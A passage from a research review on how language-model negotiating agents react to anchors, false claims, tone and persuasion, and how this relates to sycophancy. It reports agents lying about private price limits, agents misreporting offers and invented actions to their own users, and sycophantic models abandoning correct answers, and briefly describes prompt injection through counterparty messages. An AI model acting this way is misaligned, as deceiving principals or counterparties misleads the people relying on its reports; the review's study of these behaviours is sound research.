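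The buyer eventually accepted 50, reasoning in its trace that the price was well below 60 and that the seller's distress suggested 50 was "truly their bottom line". The seller had written privately that it would try for 50 while acting as if it were at breaking point. The buyer had recognized this tactic at the start of the negotiation but believed it by the end. The buyer didn't write that the opening of 80 also made 50 look cheap, but an agent can be influenced by a number without mentioning it.

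Private reasoning is still more informative than the messages alone. Liang and Xu used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare the two in 13,023 turns of their supply-chain negotiation. The model labelled 56.5% of the turns as combining public appeals to fairness with purely self-interested private reasoning. An analyst who saw only the messages might have concluded that the offers were motivated by fairness. But nobody checked the labels against human judgments, and Liang and Xu call them exploratory.

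It is harder to establish that the stated reason caused the offer. Sadab and colleagues found that when an agent identified the other side's attempt at persuasion in its trace, the odds that it would give money on that turn were about a third lower, even compared with the same model's other turns. Noticing the attempt may have helped the agent refuse, or it may have been going to refuse anyway and written a trace to match. Sadab and colleagues warn that some of their results on traces partly reflect "the trace announcing the decision". They also cite Miles Turpin and others, who found that models' written reasoning can misrepresent how the models reached an answer.

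An agent may fail to act on a fact it clearly has. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), agents bargained over a single good, and Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have cost it money, although it knew its own value or cost. In one game, only a safeguard in the software stopped the trade.

Researchers can study anchoring by taking measurements inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* traced the effect of irrelevant numbers in multiple-choice questions through small Qwen and Llama models. High and low anchors acted through largely the same internal pathways. Pathways found in a base model were a less reliable guide to the version trained to follow instructions, so researchers would need to examine the same model that negotiates. Nobody appears to have taken such measurements during a negotiation.

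Researchers can also experiment by editing the trace. They could stop a buyer just before it makes an offer, replace "80 is a tactic" with "80 reflects the seller's costs", and let the model continue. If the offer stayed the same, that sentence probably didn't determine it. If the offer rose, the sentence can affect the price, although the buyer's original reasoning might still have left out the number's influence.

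## Whether agents accept a counterparty's claims and framing

A seller can pressure a buyer without changing its price, for example by stating a market rate, pleading hardship or taking a friendly tone. To measure the effect, a researcher has to know what the buyer would have done without the message, and to tell apart several responses that look alike in a transcript.

### Four responses to a claimed market rate

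In this invented example, a buyer's agent is about to offer 400 for a used printer because it needs a repair. The seller then writes, "The market rate for this model is 500." The table gives four possible replies.

| Response | Reply from the buyer's agent | What the claim changed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the claim | "Thanks, I see that the market rate is 500. My offer is 400." | The wording |
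| Believing it | "My offer is 400." (In private, the agent raises its estimate of the market rate from 430 to 490.) | The agent's estimate |
| Conceding because of it | "I doubt the rate is that high, but I'll pay 450 to settle this." | The offer |
| Adopting its standard of comparison | "The market rate is 450, not 500, so I'll pay 450." | The argument about what sets the price |

In the last reply, the agent disputes the seller's figure in a tough tone, but it accepts that the market rate should decide the price and no longer mentions the repair.

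An agent can show several of these responses at once, and each has to be measured separately. Repetition is visible in the transcript. To measure belief, a researcher has to ask the agent for its own estimate before and after the claim. To detect a concession, the researcher has to run the same negotiation without the claim and compare the offers. To detect an adopted standard, the researcher could have the seller justify the same price by the market rate in some negotiations and by its costs in others, then check which argument the buyer takes up. No experiment on negotiating agents appears to have made that last comparison.

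Because even an uncheckable claim can be informative, an experiment on credulity also needs to show whether the belief cost the agent anything.

### Lies about private limits

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, gave agents a reason to lie and measured who gained. A buyer and a seller bargained over cheap goods such as rice, soap or a can of tuna. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. The most the buyer would accept paying was always above the least the seller would take, so every failed negotiation was a missed deal that could have benefited both.

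The researchers varied whether both agents, only one or neither knew the other side's limit. An agent that didn't know the limit knew the range from which the software had drawn it. For rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. Five models each played both sides, with 80 negotiations in each condition.

GPT-5.2 read each conversation alongside the true limits and scored the agents' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant technically true but misleading statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. For credulity, 2 meant evaluating claims critically, 3 meant tending to trust them, and 4 meant trusting them even against the agent's own interest.

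When only one side was informed, its honesty averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. The uninformed side's credulity averaged between 2.2 and 2.7. When each agent knew only its own limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller overstated its minimum price by about a dollar, a large lie for goods that cost a few dollars.

The lies did not pay, however. The table shows the buyer's average share of the gains, counting failed negotiations as zero.

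| Model | Both informed | Only seller informed | Only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.519 | 0.701 | 0.318 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.564 | 0.694 | 0.351 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.533 | 0.661 | 0.369 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.501 | 0.592 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.561 | 0.583 | 0.345 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers kept 29% of the gains when only they knew the buyer's limit, compared with 48% when both sides were informed. Bargaining theory predicts the reverse, because a seller who knows the most a buyer will pay can hold out for a price near it.

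Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent made an extreme first bid and the informed agent conceded towards it. If so, the agent that lied was also anchored. But the agents chose their own bids, so the results don't establish that anchoring occurred. The informed agent may instead have opened close to the even split because it could calculate it, while the uninformed agent opened further from it. Assigning the uninformed agent's first bid would distinguish the two explanations.

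The result also depends on how the paper's labels are read. Its definition of the two one-sided conditions can be read as swapping which agent was informed, in which case the informed side would have gained, as theory predicts. That wording is probably a slip, because the results tables, the sample transcript and the training experiments all use the labels as the table above does. One sentence of the discussion also contradicts the tables by attributing the price differences to concessions by the uninformed side.

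Of the four responses, this design is best at detecting repetition. The judge scored what agents wrote and did, so a buyer who politely accepted a false cost and then bid low could still count as credulous. The design can't show how much anyone conceded because of a lie, since it has no condition in which the informed agent knew the same things but could not lie.

*AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an article about research first published as *Talking terms*, puts more emphasis on the harm from deception. The agents played suppliers and retailers who negotiated a wholesale price and an order quantity under uncertain demand. The design followed an earlier experiment on people, with eight groups of three suppliers and three retailers, and costs and prices that changed at random between negotiations. The researchers compared the agents' prices,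 quantities, total profit and supplier's share of the profit with the human results.

Kirshner and colleagues report that misleading the agents can make agreements less fair, but the article gives no details on which side lost or how much. One possible cause is that the agents were readier than people to reach a deal, which the researchers attribute to a short-sighted view that any agreement is better than none. An agent with that tendency might accept a bad price after a false claim about costs, even if it didn't believe the claim. The outcomes the researchers list would show that the agent conceded, but not whether it believed the claim.

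Both people and agents negotiated better when they shared cost data, so ignoring every statement about costs would have a price too.

### Sellers trained for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. The reward was the trained agent's share of the gains and included no bonus for lying.

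Sellers trained this way raised the price by 35% or 47% of the bargaining range, depending on the training algorithm, against an untrained buyer that didn't know the seller's limit. With the more effective algorithm, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. The sellers' honesty scores fell by up to 0.72. When the buyer was trained instead, the price fell by about 45% of the range and the buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35.

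The transcripts suggest that the higher prices did not come from better lies. In one comparison, the model wrote nearly the same bland pleasantries before and after training, and only its price demands changed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the damage came from the offers rather than the language. The buyer's loss is therefore stronger evidence of yielding to aggressive numbers than of believing false claims.

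Training one model to play both roles also produced an unfair split. When the model bargained with itself, prices mostly favoured the seller and more negotiations failed. When only one side was informed, the total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available.

### Recommendations when the price is fixed

It is easier to tell whether an agent believes a counterparty's claims when the two aren't haggling. GLEE is a competition in which agents play economic games against a shared pool of people and other agents. In its persuasion game, a seller who knows whether a product is good or bad recommends buying it or passing. The price is fixed, so the buyer can respond only to the recommendation, the seller's record and the known odds of a good product.

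Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, describes an agent that sometimes recommended bad products on purpose. Buyers still bought in 60% to 74% of the rounds with these false recommendations, depending on the moral language in the message.

A purchase after a lie isn't proof of gullibility. If p is the chance of a good product, v its value to the buyer and u the value of a bad one, the seller can recommend bad products at a rate of up to

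q = p(v − price) / ((1 − p)(price − u))

before a rational buyer does better by ignoring the recommendation. Suppose the price is 50, a good product is worth 80, a bad one is worth 20, and 40% of products are good. The formula gives q = 2/3. Out of 100 products, the seller then recommends all 40 good ones and 40 of the 60 bad ones. A buyer who follows every recommendation gets products worth 50 on average and breaks even, although half of them are bad. To call a purchase a mistake, a researcher has to know how often this seller lies and what the buyer had seen of its record.

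Buyers in the live games did learn from that record. After discovering one false recommendation, some bought less for the rest of the game, and the seller lost more than it had gained from the lie. Arnold therefore limited how often the agent could lie in the first three rounds and stopped it from lying after three refusals in a row.

When the agent was the buyer, it estimated a seller's reliability from its own purchases:

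estimated chance of a good product = (k × p + good purchases) / (k + all purchases)

The constant k sets how many purchases it takes to outweigh the starting estimate, p. With p = 0.4 and k = 5, one bad purchase lowers the estimate from 0.40 to 0.33, and five lower it to 0.20. An early version kept giving distrusted sellers another chance. Across 102 live games, only 4.2% of these second-chance purchases were good, compared with 76.3% of purchases from trusted sellers, so Arnold removed the second chances.

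Suspicion also lowered the agent's scores here. In tests against simulated opponents, replacing the estimates of trust with fixed assumptions raised the agent's average score in persuasion games from 0.269 to 0.312. Arnold kept the trust model to protect against deceptive sellers in live play.

### Moral language and other ways of making the same pitch

Arnold's agent also chose one of five moral themes for each message: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. A language model then wrote the message around that theme. The agent favored themes that had worked before but still tried the others.

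Across 9,337 persuasion messages, buyers made a purchase after 65.8% of those that appealed to loyalty and 30.9% of those that appealed to care. Half of the care messages honestly advised the buyer not to buy, which explains much of the gap. Among messages that recommended a purchase, the rates were 68.4% for loyalty and 49.8% for care. Buyers made a purchase after 62.4% of messages that relied on evidence and 44.1% of those that relied on intuition.

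The pattern was much weaker where the parties bargained over money. Across 7,558 price-negotiation messages, acceptance rates ranged from 2.8% to 5.1% by theme, and the differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). In games about splitting a fixed sum, theme and acceptance were only weakly related. Arnold suggests that words matter most when the buyer has nothing else to base a decision on, and that in a price negotiation the price offered matters more.

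The data fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because the software chose the themes in response to earlier results. If it met a trusting buyer and happened to start with loyalty, the early success would lead it to use loyalty again, and the theme would seem to cause results that came from the buyer's trust. The price-negotiation result doesn't rule out an effect either, since 5.1% is nearly twice 2.8%. Arnold notes that only a randomized choice of theme would show what the wording caused.

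### Changing the words while keeping the terms

Telling an agent to use a certain tone is a poor test of wording, as an older experiment shows. In NegotiationArena, Bianchi and colleagues told some agents to act desperate and others to act aggressively. Pretending to be desperate raised an agent's payoff by about 20% against GPT-4. But like Takenami and colleagues' instruction to open high, the persona may have changed the agent's offers throughout, so it isn't clear whether the payoff rose because of the pleas or the prices.

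Liang and Xu tested the opposite change in their supply-chain negotiations by removing the messages and leaving only numerical offers, while keeping the terms of trade and the information the same. GPT-5-mini buyers' share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. The split generally shifted towards buyers with the weaker OpenAI models, but it shifted towards sellers with Google's mid-level and strongest models.

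That comparison shows that language affected concessions, but it doesn't identify the cause. Messages were removed for both sides at once, so GPT-5-mini buyers may have gained because sellers could no longer persuade them or because the buyers' own messages no longer led them to make generous offers. The agents may also have planned their prices differently when they no longer had to justify them.

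The language in which agents negotiate is also part of the wording. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), Sinha, Kumar and colleagues had four older OpenAI and Anthropic models play 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi. In the buying and selling game, where 20 units were at stake, sellers gained an average of 7.1 units in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the other languages, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

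Language made more difference in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players accepted 93.1% of the time in English and 84.4% in Gujarati, although the average first offer was almost the same (43.3 and 43.2 out of 100). In Punjabi, the average first offer was only 38.0. Sinha and colleagues changed the language for both players, so the study can't separate the effect of language on proposals from its effect on responses. The study also varied only the language agents used, not their claims or standards of comparison.

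### A counterparty whose words can't change its price

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, which isolates the effect of wording much better because a program fixes the counterparty's price before a language model writes the message. The program then draws a mood (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (ready to concede, holding firm or applying pressure) to guide the wording.

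In two of the program's several versions, the mood and posture reflect how the counterparty actually bargains, so a friendly message indicates a conciliatory opponent. Two matching versions follow the same kinds of pricing rules but mute these signals. An agent that ignored tone would do about equally well in both pairs, while one that used the signals sensibly would do better in the first pair.

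All 13 models did worse when the signals were present. The loss ranged from 0.9% of the bargaining range for GPT-5.4 to 6.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, or $9 to $63 per negotiation if the buyer's and seller's limits were $1,000 apart. Chance would not easily explain the losses of nine of the models, and the pattern across all 13 was very unlikely to be chance.

This is the best evidence that wording alone can cost an agent money. The wording was truthful, so an agent can lose without being lied to. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain erratically. The average loss doesn't distinguish between these two effects. A researcher could separate them by comparing the agent's next offer after a warm message and after a threatening one, at the same counterparty price.

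Most models got their lowest results on the benchmark's hardball version, but that version also changes how the program sets prices, so the effect of the threats can't be separated out from its results.

TERMS-Bench detects concessions, and the beliefs that agents report in each round could also reveal changes in belief. It is less informative about how agents handle factual claims, because an agent may respond differently to a message that states a false market rate than to one that sounds impatient.

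Zhang and colleagues also ran a version based on Amazon price histories for 831 products. Each agent saw the product, its category and a public reference price. The loss from informative wording was smaller in this version for all 11 models tested in both, typically by 4 percentage points. They suggest the reference price partly protected the agents from overreacting to tone.

The explanation is plausible because an agent with an independent figure has less need to read the seller's mood. But the Amazon version also had a much wider range of permitted prices, and the bargaining range was a much smaller share of it, so the reference price may not fully explain the result. The software supplied that price, and if a seller had supplied it instead, relying on it could have made the agent easier to mislead.

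### Letting a program set the price

If wording leads a model to make worse offers, a principal can take the offers out of the model's hands. A separate program computes each price, and the language model only writes the message that goes with it. Arnold's agent works this way. In price negotiations, the program sets its offer as

price = r + (1 − t^(1/β)) × (a − r)

where r is the agent's own limit, a is its opening price, and t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. The parameter β controls the pace. A seller with a limit of 40 and an opening of 80 would ask for 60 halfway through if β is 1. If β is 0.5, it would still be asking for 70.

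Arnold gives examples of what he calls counter-framing, in which the language model adopted an opponent's style of argument and used it against the opponent. An ordinary agent that did this would run some of the same risk as the buyer in the printer example, which argued on the seller's terms and moved its offer. In Arnold's examples, the program had already fixed the number, so the argument could not change it.

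Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, applied the same division to freight brokers, who hire trucking companies to carry loads. A pricing system gives the broker a minimum rate, a target and a maximum. The program starts near the minimum and moves towards the target over ten rounds:

offer in round t = minimum + (t / 10)^(1/β) × (target − minimum)

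β = 3 / (gap between target and minimum, as a percentage of the minimum)

When the gap between the broker's minimum and target is small, β is large and the broker concedes early to secure the truck, whereas a wide gap makes it hold firm for longer. With a minimum of $2,000 and a target of $2,060, the gap is 3% and β is 1, so the broker offers $2,030 in round five. It offers the same amount whether the carrier opened at $2,100 or $2,500, and whatever reasons the carrier gave. The broker's program uses the carrier's price only to check whether it is at least as good as the program's own next offer, and accepts if it is.

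(The "anchor" in the paper's title has nothing to do with the bias. If the target changes during a negotiation, the program finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer and continues from there, so that its offers never fall.)

This design also protects against prompt injection, in which a message contains instructions for the model, such as an order to accept the next price. The program never processes the carrier's messages, so a hidden instruction can't reach the calculation.

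Nguyen and colleagues compared the program with a 20-billion-parameter language model that chose its own offers. The table shows the share of negotiations with scripted carriers that ended in a deal. "Savings" is the gap between the maximum rate and the rate the broker agreed to, divided by the range from minimum to maximum, for completed deals only.

| | Program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with all carriers | 64.4% | 69.6% |
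| Deals with carriers that open very high | 24.4% | 60.9% |
| Deals with carriers that barely concede | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| Savings | 0.690 | 0.642 |

The program saved more on each completed deal, but it lost many deals with the carriers most likely to exploit an anchored broker. If a failed negotiation counts as zero savings, multiplying the completion rate by the savings per completed deal gives an average of 0.644 × 0.690 = 0.444 for the program and 0.696 × 0.642 = 0.447 for the model. Taking the price away from the model therefore made almost no difference to average savings.

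The test put the program at a disadvantage, though, because the carriers that barely conceded left if the broker's offer had not risen 60% of the way to its maximum by round eight. The program never offers more than its target, which began at 50%, so it could keep these carriers only if the target rose during the negotiation. A principal who set a higher target would close more of these deals but pay more for the others.

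The language model's higher closing rate isn't clear evidence of anchoring either, because the model may have been following its instructions. It was prompted to concede faster as the deadline approached, since losing a load costs more than paying a slightly higher rate. It did lower an earlier offer an average of 2.64 times per negotiation, which a carrier could see as bad faith, but its prompt didn't prohibit this.

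A simpler safeguard lets the model make its own offers and checks the final contract. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for mid-level models and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weakest models. This check would stop a buyer with a limit of 60 from paying 61, but would still let it pay 59 after a false claim by the seller.

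### Inputs that come from the counterparty

A separate pricing program calculates the price without using the counterparty's messages, but it still needs data. If the counterparty can influence that data, it can influence the price even when its messages don't affect the language model.

The opponent's offers are the most direct route. For games about splitting a fixed sum, Arnold's program estimates how patient the other side is, because a patient opponent can afford to wait for a better split. It then claims the share

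share = (1 − opponent's patience) / (1 − own patience × opponent's patience)

where patience is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after one round of delay. In one live game, a single demand raised the program's estimate of the opponent's patience from 0.819 to 0.92, and the program turned a fair opening into a large concession. If its own patience were 0.9, for example, its claim would have fallen from 69% of the money to 47%. The opponents that caused such jumps were erratic, so their demands said little about how patient they were.

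The program, not a language model, inferred too much from one number, but the effect on the principal is the same as if a model had been anchored. Arnold responded by limiting how far each offer can move the estimate. Against a simulated rational opponent, this reduced the average error after three consistent offers from 0.053 to 0.023. But the program also gives extra weight to a demand that an opponent repeats, so it could still mistake a stubborn opponent for a patient one.

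In price negotiations, the program infers the opponent's limit only from outright rejections, not from counteroffers, so the opening price can't distort its estimate. Rejections still aren't fully reliable, because a seller may reject a price it could accept in the hope of a better one.

Carriers' claims could also affect the broker's offers through market data. Nguyen and colleagues' pricing system takes in live market signals and can change the broker's target during a negotiation. If those signals include carriers' own asking prices, or if the language model can pass on a "market rate" from a carrier's message, a carrier could supply a false rate. If that rate raises the target from $2,060 to $2,200 before the negotiation starts, the program's final offer also rises to $2,200, even though its calculation is correct.

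Because the program never lowers its offers, the error is then hard to undo. By round nine, it would have offered about $2,141, and it would hold there even if someone then corrected the target to $2,060. In the main tests, where changes in the target were honest, the program had to hold in this way in 3.2% of negotiations, and only 29.7% of those ended in a deal.

Finally, the program needs the carrier's message turned into a number, and a model doing this could pick the wrong one. If a carrier wrote, "I need 2,500, though I'd normally get 2,900 for this route," and the model recorded 2,900 as the offer, the program could reject a price it would have accepted. Nguyen and colleagues' test against carriers played by language models doesn't cover this risk, because the broker sent messages from templates and had no language model of its own.

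A researcher could test the complete system by sending it identical offers with and without a false market rate in the message, and recording the program's inputs and prices. If the inputs stayed the same, the separation would have worked, even if the model's reply repeated the false rate. If the target changed, the principal would need to restrict where it can come from, for example to a price list that the counterparty can't edit.

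## How the effect relates to sycophancy and persuasion

An agent may raise its offer because a seller is friendly or keeps insisting, regardless of the price the seller names. Such concessions could come from sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or please the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy or its task. But researchers have mostly studied sycophancy toward the person a model is helping, and a negotiating agent talks mainly to the other side.

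### Where sycophancy comes from

Developers usually train a chat model in at least three stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of instructions and good responses. In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of responses, and the chat model learns to produce the preferred kind more often.

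Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task, and proposed that preference training was partly responsible. In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic response above a correct one, so training on these judgments rewards agreement.

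Later measurements suggest that much of a model's sycophancy appears before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The tests measured whether a model dropped correct answers when challenged, agreed with the user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's score on every test was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

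This doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models already trained on preferences, so the smaller models may have picked up sycophancy from them. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred responses in the preference data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal signals. Sharma and colleagues' explanation predicts this difference, even if preference training added little to the scores.

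Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, also concluded that the starting model mattered more than the preference data. But their two starting models, from the Qwen and Llama families, had already been trained to follow instructions, so the difference between them may come from that training as well as from pretraining.

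### Claims before an answer and objections after it

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers disagree about the cause of sycophancy partly because they have measured two different behaviours. A model may defer to a claim included with the question, or it may abandon an answer it has already given when the user objects. Yao and colleagues tested both behaviours on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using 13 versions of open models that ranged from base models, which have had only pretraining, to released ones.

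They also separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The gap is the model's lead for its own answer over the one that the claim names, and the push is the part of this lead that the claim removes:

gap = ln(probability of own answer / probability of named answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and another answer 10%. The gap between them, measured as the log of their ratio, is ln 8 = 2.08. After someone claims that the other answer is right, the probabilities are 50% and 40%, so the gap falls to 0.22, a push of 1.86. The model keeps its answer, but the same push would have changed it if the probabilities had started at 60% and 20%, a gap of 1.10.

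Post-training made the gaps two to twenty times larger. A released model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the claim just as much weight. Similarly, a buyer's agent that rarely changes its offer could be firm about its valuation without being more sceptical of the seller.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's statement generally moved it more than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons of speakers and wordings, the same speaker or wording had the larger effect in both the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. Later training mostly changed the size of the differences.

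An objection made after the model answered had a different effect. When the user wrote, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept correct answers, especially those they held firmly. Most of the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely. Of the fifth they held most firmly, they abandoned 6% to 52%.

Naming an alternative changed even more answers. When models read "I think the answer is B" before answering, the versions with later training switched to the wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they had got right, and when they read it after answering, they switched on 61% to 100%. Several gave up the answers they were surest of almost as often as those they were least sure of. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence should have kept the answers it was surest of. Qwen2.5's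 released version kept most of these, switching on about a quarter.

Yang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because their base models also gave up many correct answers when challenged. But their challenges escalated from a simple objection to appeals to authority, justifications and citations, and a model that keeps its answer when asked "are you sure?" may still change it when given a citation.

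A counteroffer rejects the agent's figure and names another, so it has the same form as the message that overturned the most answers. If the result carries over to negotiation, an agent that states its own price first could become easier to move off that price. But it may not carry over, because a negotiating agent's instructions normally tell it that the other side has different interests. The models tested were also mostly small ones from 2024, and they answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

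### Whom a negotiating agent would please

In these experiments, the person who makes the claim is also the person the model serves. In a negotiation, the agent serves a principal, who usually writes the instructions at the start and then says nothing, while a different party, the counterparty, writes a new message every round. Sycophancy would lead the agent to concede if it tries to please whoever is talking, but to bargain harder if it tries to please its principal.

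The conversation format may make this worse, since the counterparty's messages can arrive in the user role, as they do in NegotiationArena. But moving those messages out of the user role might not solve the problem. When Yao and colleagues removed the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, the models still deferred to claims.

How the text identifies the speaker may matter more. A user who insisted on an answer generally moved the models more than a user who merely suggested it. When the speaker was a professor or a stranger, the reverse was true, and "insisted" had less effect than "said". An insistent seller might therefore get more from an agent that reads the seller's messages as if a user had written them than from one that reads, "The seller insists that the price is 500." Researchers could test this by sending the same message in both forms.

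In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) propose, as a possible explanation for their results, that training for agreeableness makes agents concede too early and accept the counterparty's framing, even when this is bad strategy. They say their experiments did not test this explanation.

In the bargaining game, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent earned 2 points per unit of A and 1 per unit of B, and the other had the opposite values. The best division gives each agent all of the good it values more, for a total of 400 points. Splitting both goods equally gives 300, or 75% of the maximum. When two copies of a small Llama model negotiated freely and reached a deal, they averaged 75.3% of the maximum, and a second Llama model averaged 76.1%.

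Agreeable agents might settle for equal shares, but so might agents that missed a better trade. The total score doesn't show whether either agent gave in, because if one handed over everything, the other would receive 100 + 200 = 300 points, the same total as an equal split. To test the conjecture, researchers would need to pair the agent with a fixed opponent, vary how agreeable its training made it, and measure each side's share.

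Evidence from other negotiations is mixed. In Cosentino and colleagues' car sales, Qwen3 sellers made concessions without getting anything in return, which fits the conjecture, but Qwen3 buyers, which had the same training, did not. If agreeableness was the cause, something about the buyer's role must have suppressed it.

A principal can also make an agent more eager to please by accident. Murthy and colleagues asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They then fitted a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people:

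value of a remark = a × information + b × kindness + c × impression

Here "information" is how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, "kindness" is how good it makes the listener feel, and "impression" is how well it shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. When the prompt asked for an assistant that made people feel good rather than informing them, the models gave little weight to information or actual kindness and a lot to appearing kind. Murthy and colleagues had expected this pattern from a sycophantic speaker, and it was stronger when the models were allowed a small amount of reasoning.

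A shop that tells its agent to keep customers happy might therefore make it more compliant in negotiations, and letting it reason before it replies might not help. But the experiment measured whether the model chose a tactful phrase, and a model can be tactful without changing its price.

### When the principal joins the conversation

If agents concede because only the counterparty is talking to them, they should bargain harder when their principal talks to them too. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations in seven games with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7 Plus. In half of the negotiations, neither principal took part, and each agent received its principal's preferences in its prompt. In the other half, one side's principal took part, simulated by GPT-5.6 Terra. That side's agent learned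 the preferences by talking to the simulated principal, could consult it during the negotiation and needed its consent to finalize a deal.

Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Their opening offers were 0.30 standard deviations more ambitious, and their average concession was 0.37 standard deviations smaller. The gain ranged from 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a statistically insignificant 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. It also varied by game, with no significant gain in the two games where the sides divided several kinds of goods.

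The gain may have little to do with sycophancy, because a user who gives good advice and can refuse a bad deal would help even an agent with no sycophantic tendency. In a further test, the gain disappeared (−0.3%) when the user sent only fixed messages such as "I'll leave it to you". It was 7.0% when the user took a full part in the opening consultation but was passive afterwards. The gain therefore depended on what the user told the agent, not just on the user's presence in the conversation.

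The user's presence also had drawbacks. Agents misreported offers, claimed to have done things they hadn't, or put unjustified pressure on their own users in 14.3% of games. One told its user that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. With a passive user, the rate was still 8.6%. Agents misled the counterparty or otherwise behaved improperly towards it in 5.5% of games with a user, compared with 2.6% without one. None of this conduct was associated with higher payouts.

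Agents also presented flexible preferences as fixed in 17.4% of games with a user and 2.9% without. One user described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the counterparty that it was non-negotiable. The agents may have been trying to please the user by appearing tough, but Pan and colleagues did not test why it happened. They also did not vary how warm or insistent the counterparty was, so the results can't show whether having a user makes an agent less susceptible to either.

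Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or improperly pressured its user in 50% of games, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A user who joins the conversation with an agent like Claude Haiku 4.5 may get a better deal but a less reliable account of how the agent reached it.

### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

A counterparty can also give reasons. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), another speaker argued over several rounds for false answers to factual questions, and Llama-3.1-70B adopted them 60.8% of the time on average. In a separate test, the model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after the user asked whether it was sure.

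Training a model to resist every challenge would lower these figures, but it would also stop the model from accepting corrections. The researchers therefore tried to train both skills. Two smaller models answered trivia questions separately and then argued, and at each turn the software collected several alternative replies. Some replies came from instructions to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, and others from instructions to be accepting or resistant. The alternatives formed a tree of possible conversations, and each reply received the score

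score = 1 if its answer is correct (otherwise 0) + scores of all the replies that follow directly from it

A reply scores higher if it is correct and if it leads to correct answers later. The researchers paired higher-scoring replies with lower-scoring alternatives from the same point in the conversation, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. They trained one version only on examples of resisting persuasion, one only on examples of accepting it, and one on an equal mix. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

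| Training | Adopts misinformation | Keeps a correct answer when challenged | Accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training the large model only to resist persuasion cut its adoption of misinformation by three quarters, but it then accepted hardly any corrections. It didn't even get better at keeping correct answers, partly because in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer. The two smaller models did get better at this, but their acceptance of corrections fell from about 60% to about 20%. Training the large model only to accept persuasion raised its acceptance of corrections by 4.7 points and lowered its success in keeping correct answers by 12.8 points.

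The balanced version did better in both directions, though it adopted somewhat more misinformation than the version trained only to resist. In Mistral-7B, an older small model, balanced training lowered the acceptance of corrections from 65.6% to 59.2%, about as much as results varied between training runs.

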